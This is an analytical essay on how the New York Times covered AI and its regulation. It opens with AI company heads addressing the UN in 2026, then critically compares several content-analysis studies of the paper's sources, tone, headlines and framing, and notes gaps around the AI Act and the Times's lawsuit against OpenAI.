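On 22 September 2026, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, and that he would not stifle the growth of something he called bigger than the Industrial Revolution. But the next day, the heads of two leading American AI companies asked the Security Council for global cooperation. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted international standards, fast and accurate reporting of incidents, and secure channels for companies and governments to share them. Dario Amodei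 of Anthropic said that AI, if managed poorly, could be a risk to humanity as a whole.

This was a marked change of emphasis for Altman, who in Paris had dismissed the need for further restrictions in Europe. Amodei had called the summit a missed opportunity. Both men now said they would slow down releases if they saw a threat. ABC News reported that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for the industry to "pace the frontier". Without that detail, readers would have had only the companies' own account of their restraint.

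These meetings count against MacCarthy's hope that Paris had pushed the worst fears out of policy for good, though they do not settle whether those fears are justified. They also fit Roose's argument better than the views of the policymakers he criticised, since the warnings he thought governments were missing in 2025 had reached the Security Council 19 months later. By then the White House was the outlier, and Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump's position even with that of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Many reports from Paris had described a world turning away from safety, but Wildeford had warned that week against treating the new mood as permanent and predicted that the consensus would look different in 2026.

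## What content analyses of the Times's AI reporting found

Several groups of researchers have coded sets of Times articles about AI. These studies show the paper's routine coverage better than a single column like Kevin Roose's. Some of their results seem to conflict, mostly because the studies measured different things in different years.

### Whom the Times quotes

The most critical analysis is by Hanna Barakat, a researcher at The Maybe, a firm that works on the politics of technology. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) examined a sample of Times articles from January to March 2024. She found that 67% of the people quoted and 61% of the people mentioned worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. *Selective Perspectives*, the longer report behind that article, put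 civil society's share of the people quoted at 6%.

Her published summaries don't include the number of articles or the coding rules. A share of 67% is much more reliable if it comes from 600 people than from 60. It is also unclear how she classified, for example, a professor who advises a company.

The choice of articles could also raise the industry's share. One article in the sample reported that a judge had dismissed a lawsuit by X, Elon Musk's social media company, against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group. Barakat objected that the reporter quoted the group's chief executive and then moved on to Musk's other lawsuits instead of discussing how platforms are restricting researchers' access to data. The complaint is reasonable, but the article is only loosely about AI, and stories like it provide little evidence of whom the paper quotes on regulation.

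By coincidence, industry also accounted for 67% of the meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament registered in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. A reporter who quoted people in proportion to how much they lobbied would reproduce the imbalance without favouring anyone.

Barakat also looked at how the Times used the word "expert". Several articles called people from the industry "AI experts", while another called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert". She argued that the qualifier implies that real expertise sits inside the companies. But "outside" can also add credibility by showing that the professor has no stake in the product, and a single example can't settle which meaning was usual. She also made the broader and stronger observation that academics and people from civil society appeared less often, and typically as sceptics,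 whatever the substance of their claims.

In one sentence Barakat took from the Times, unnamed "civil society groups and academics" warn that debates over competition with China could hurt efforts to regulate AI's potential harms. Barakat thought this reduced the critics to a list of fears. The sentence does give readers a serious policy argument, that rivalry can become an excuse for not regulating, but the argument is easy to overlook without a named critic or a proposal.

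She counted 180 uses of "chatbot" or "chatbots" in the sample and fewer than 20 of "large language models" and "natural language processing", the technologies behind them. The distinction matters in an article about the A.I. Act, which sets different duties for chatbots and the models that run them, although a general newspaper has good reason to prefer the familiar word.

### Whether industry sources make the coverage favourable

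Barakat's percentages cover only sources, but Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen's *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) also measured tone. It analyzed 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022, with 60 from the Times, 48 from The Washington Post and 100 from The Wall Street Journal. Three trained graduate students coded each article on 40 points, including whether it gave more weight to AI's benefits or its costs. Their agreement generally exceeded 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

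Costs dominated in 43% of the Times articles and benefits in 38%. In a sample of 60, that is 26 articles against 23, so the Times leaned critical by only three articles. The Post was more critical, and the Journal much more favourable. The study's conclusion that coverage was cautious is based more on the language than on these totals. Grand promises were rare, and journalists wrote more often about AI that had fallen short of earlier claims. For example, a July 2021 Times article on Watson, a system IBM had once promoted heavily, reported that "the grand visions of the past are gone".

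Across the three papers, benefits dominated in 71% of articles that cited only people invested in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12% of articles that cited no such people. University researchers describing their own systems counted as invested, which is useful because an academic title doesn't make someone neutral about a tool they built.

The Times was the paper least likely to follow this pattern. Among its articles that cited only invested people, 38% still emphasised costs, against 7% at the Journal, because the journalists added their own criticism. The three papers together had only 52 such articles, so the Times's percentage is based on a small number of articles. Still, it shows how Barakat's finding can be consistent with the cautious tone, since most of the quotations can come from people in the industry while the reporter adds the doubts.

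The two studies also count sources differently. Vicsek and colleagues recorded whether an article cited anyone from a given group. About 75% of the articles in the three papers cited someone from business, and 64% cited a researcher, programmer or other expert from outside the companies. This method can make sourcing look more balanced than a count of people would. An article that quotes five executives and one professor counts once for each group, although 83% of the people quoted are from industry.

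Both studies found that advocacy groups barely appeared, though they used different methods on articles about two years apart. Only eight of the 208 articles cited an activist, and costs dominated in seven of those. This is the best-supported finding about the Times's sources, and it matters for coverage of the A.I. Act because rights groups were among the main critics of the final deal.

### A critical paper, compared with what?

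*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) analysed 30 years of Times coverage and found growing concern about loss of control, ethics and jobs, alongside growing hopes for healthcare and education. *Tracing the Legitimacy of Artificial Intelligence* (Korneeva and Salge) used 2,543 Times articles from 1980 to 2020. Both teams treated the newspaper as a record of what society thought, so their studies don't show how far its editors' choices differed from public opinion.

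Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, analyzed 3,098 articles published from January 2010 to May 2021, with 454 from the Times and the rest from The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo. Software scored each article by how close its words were in meaning to a list of positive and negative terms. The Times had the lowest average score, at −0.15, followed by The Guardian at −0.02, Wired at 0.08 and Gizmodo at 0.32.

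The gap between the Times and The Guardian is small beside the variation within the Times itself, where scores had a standard deviation of 0.85. Individual reporters also affect such averages. Cade Metz alone wrote close to 200 articles for Wired and the Times. And the comparison group matters a great deal: the Times was the most negative of four outlets when two of the others were technology magazines, but it came between the Post and the Journal in the later study of three dailies. (Dennis Nguyen worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.)

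Nguyen and Hekman suggested that politics might explain the difference, since the Times and The Guardian both lean left. A comparison of more than 7,500 articles from May 2019 to May 2021, described in Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI* (2023), offers some support. The liberal outlets included the Times and The Washington Post, and the conservative ones included the Journal and the New York Post. Vicsek and colleagues note that the liberal outlets were more critical of AI.

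A simpler explanation is that American newspapers are negative about most things. Piper and Pearman (2026) tested this in *The Many Morals of AI*, using articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used language models to extract each story's lesson and judge its tone, with a comparison group of articles that mentioned AI but were mainly about something else. In North America, 33% of the articles about AI were negative, compared with 41% of the comparison group. In the other regions, 13% to 15% of the articles about AI were negative.

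North American stories about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson. The gap shrank to five points once Piper and Pearman accounted for the generally darker tone. Their results are by region, with no figure for the Times, but they make a critical article about AI weaker evidence of special hostility towards it. The studies that do report figures for the Times compare it with other papers, not with its own articles on banks, hospitals or Congress.

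### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five months after the sample of the three dailies ended. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024), a University of Málaga study, is based on 1,682 headlines about AI from ten European and American newspapers, 273 from the six months before the release and 1,409 from the six months after.

They wanted to measure "AI anxiety", meaning the impression that AI is an alien force beyond human control. Their index scores each headline from 0 to 10 using nine features. A headline scores higher if, for instance, it makes AI the subject of the verb, is phrased as a question or refers to an uncertain future, or names no particular person or place.

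The Times had one of the three highest anxiety scores, with The Guardian and the Manchester Evening News. Its score fell after ChatGPT's release, as did those of three of the other four national papers. The index fell by 7% for the national papers as a group and rose by 61% for the regional papers. Sanguinetti and Palomo thought that papers which suddenly began writing about AI lacked the expertise to do it soberly. The Times doesn't fit this explanation well, because its score fell even though its AI headlines increased 10.69-fold. The San Francisco Chronicle's increased 10.70-fold, and its anxiety score rose by half.

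The index may also penalise good headlines. The researchers cite one from the Times in October 2022, "Generative A.I. Is Here. Who Should Control It?", as hard to classify as positive or negative. It asks a question, names nobody and makes AI the subject. The index treats all three features as signs of anxiety, but the headline is also a fair summary of the problem that legislators in Brussels were about to face. The index's features also had an internal consistency of only 0.587, below the minimum of 0.7 that researchers usually look for. A high rank may therefore reflect how the Times writes headlines as much as how it presents AI.

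Sanguinetti and Palomo took the English-language newspapers' high scores as a sign of "more sensationalist and hyped coverage". The dates explain part of the apparent conflict with Vicsek and colleagues' findings, and the definitions explain much of the rest. Vicsek and colleagues defined hype as extravagant promises in the text of an article. The anxiety index covers only headlines, and it rises with threats, attention-seeking phrasing and exaggerated ideas of what AI can do.

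The ten papers also published more positive than negative headlines before and after ChatGPT, although the negative share grew. This is consistent with the Times's low score in Nguyen and Hekman's study. That study ranked four outlets against one another, and even the lowest-ranked could have published more positive than negative coverage.

### Inevitability

João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied the assumptions behind AI coverage in the Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of their article in the journal Digital Journalism, they found plenty of fascination with ChatGPT but less hype than critics of journalism had claimed. The three papers described struggles between governments, companies,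 experts and citizens, and often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Such fears were rare in the three American dailies in 2021 and 2022, which suggests that they spread with ChatGPT.

All three newspapers repeatedly expressed "open-ended technological inevitability", the idea that AI's impact is unavoidable although its course is still uncertain. Magalhães believes that journalists who present AI this way serve the interests of the big technology companies. If everyone accepts that AI is coming, the only question left is how to live with it. A company that sells hiring software, for example, then has to argue only about the conditions of sale, not about whether employers should let software rank people at all. He concedes that the companies can push AI into people's lives in ways that are hard to avoid. In his view, that doesn't excuse the newspapers, which could have given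 more space to people calling for "radical resistance".

Whether this is a fault depends on what an article calls inevitable. A journalist who expected AI in general to spread was right, and suggesting otherwise for the sake of balance would have been misleading. But legislators can evidently refuse particular uses that companies would like to sell, since the AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Companies benefit when an article implies that such uses are inevitable because the spread of AI in general is.

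The belief that powerful AI is inevitable can also help regulators, because people who hold it have more reason to want rules ready, as Roose did in his column. The Times's December 2023 headline about nations losing a race to tackle AI's harms rests on the same assumption. It appeared after Magalhães and Smit's sample ended, so it illustrates their idea but doesn't add to their evidence. The university's summary doesn't include the number of articles or how often the assumption appeared, so readers can't tell from it whether the Times relied on the assumption more than the other two papers did.

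### Regulation and the summits

Nguyen and Hekman came closest to measuring coverage of regulation. They used software to sort articles into 14 groups by vocabulary. The group they called "A.I. & Governance" grew from two articles in 2012 to 84 in 2019. Its most characteristic words included "facial", "recognition", "privacy" and "law", so much of it probably concerned the use of facial recognition by police and companies. International politics fell into a separate group about China and competition. Each article could belong to only one group, and no group was about countries making rules together. The counts combine all four outlets, so the Times's share of the growth is unknown.

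Vicsek and colleagues found that 27% of the articles they studied raised concerns about power, regulation or oversight. The Post raised these concerns more often than the Times, which wrote more about AI's technical failings.

The table lists five studies that include Times articles. Together they miss the December 2023 deal on the A.I. Act, everything after March 2024 and all the summits. The period Piper and Pearman studied includes the first two summits, but they give no separate figures for the Times or for summit coverage.

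| Study | Period | Main dates of the Act and summits it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Hekman | January 2010 to May 2021 | The Commission's proposal |
| Magalhães and Smit | June 2020 to September 2023 | The Commission's proposal |
| Vicsek and colleagues | July 2021 to June 2022 | None |
| Sanguinetti and Palomo | June 2022 to May 2023 | None |
| Barakat | January to March 2024 | The Parliament's vote |

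A search for content analyses of how the Times covered the Act or the summits found none, including from 2025 and 2026. Larger automated projects may not fill the gap. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used Times articles to choose search terms for a study of AI risks in six countries' news, but collected only 17.5% of the articles it identified because of missing pages and paywalls. Such a method tends to miss articles from subscription newspapers such as the Times.

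A study of the Times's coverage of the Act and the summits would not be hard to design. Researchers could collect every Times article that mentions either, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and separate news from columns. They could then code whether each article's opening presents AI or the rules as the danger, and classify the people quoted by sector and by whether the rules would bind them. Coding a European newspaper the same way would show which patterns are particular to the Times. Comparing the people quoted with those in the register of lobbying meetings would show whether reporters listened to a wider range of people than legislators did.

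### The lawsuit against OpenAI

In December 2023 the Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to train AI models without permission. The newspaper therefore has a financial interest in how governments treat copyright, including the A.I. Act's copyright rules for model developers. Readers might reasonably wonder whether that interest affects its reporting on the companies or the law.

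None of these studies tests that. Barakat's articles all appeared after the Times sued, and those in the other four studies in the table all appeared before. Piper and Pearman's study period includes the filing date, but they didn't examine the lawsuit. Barakat names Sam Altman as one of the two people the Times covered frequently in the three months after it sued, and OpenAI as one of the two organisations it mentioned most. The Times had clearly kept writing about its opponent, but a count of names can't show whether its coverage had become harsher.

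A proper test would compare articles about OpenAI from before and after December 2023, in the Times and in a newspaper that had not sued. A change in the Times alone would prove little, because OpenAI changed so much over the same period. Folha would be a poor comparison after August 2025, when it also sued OpenAI.
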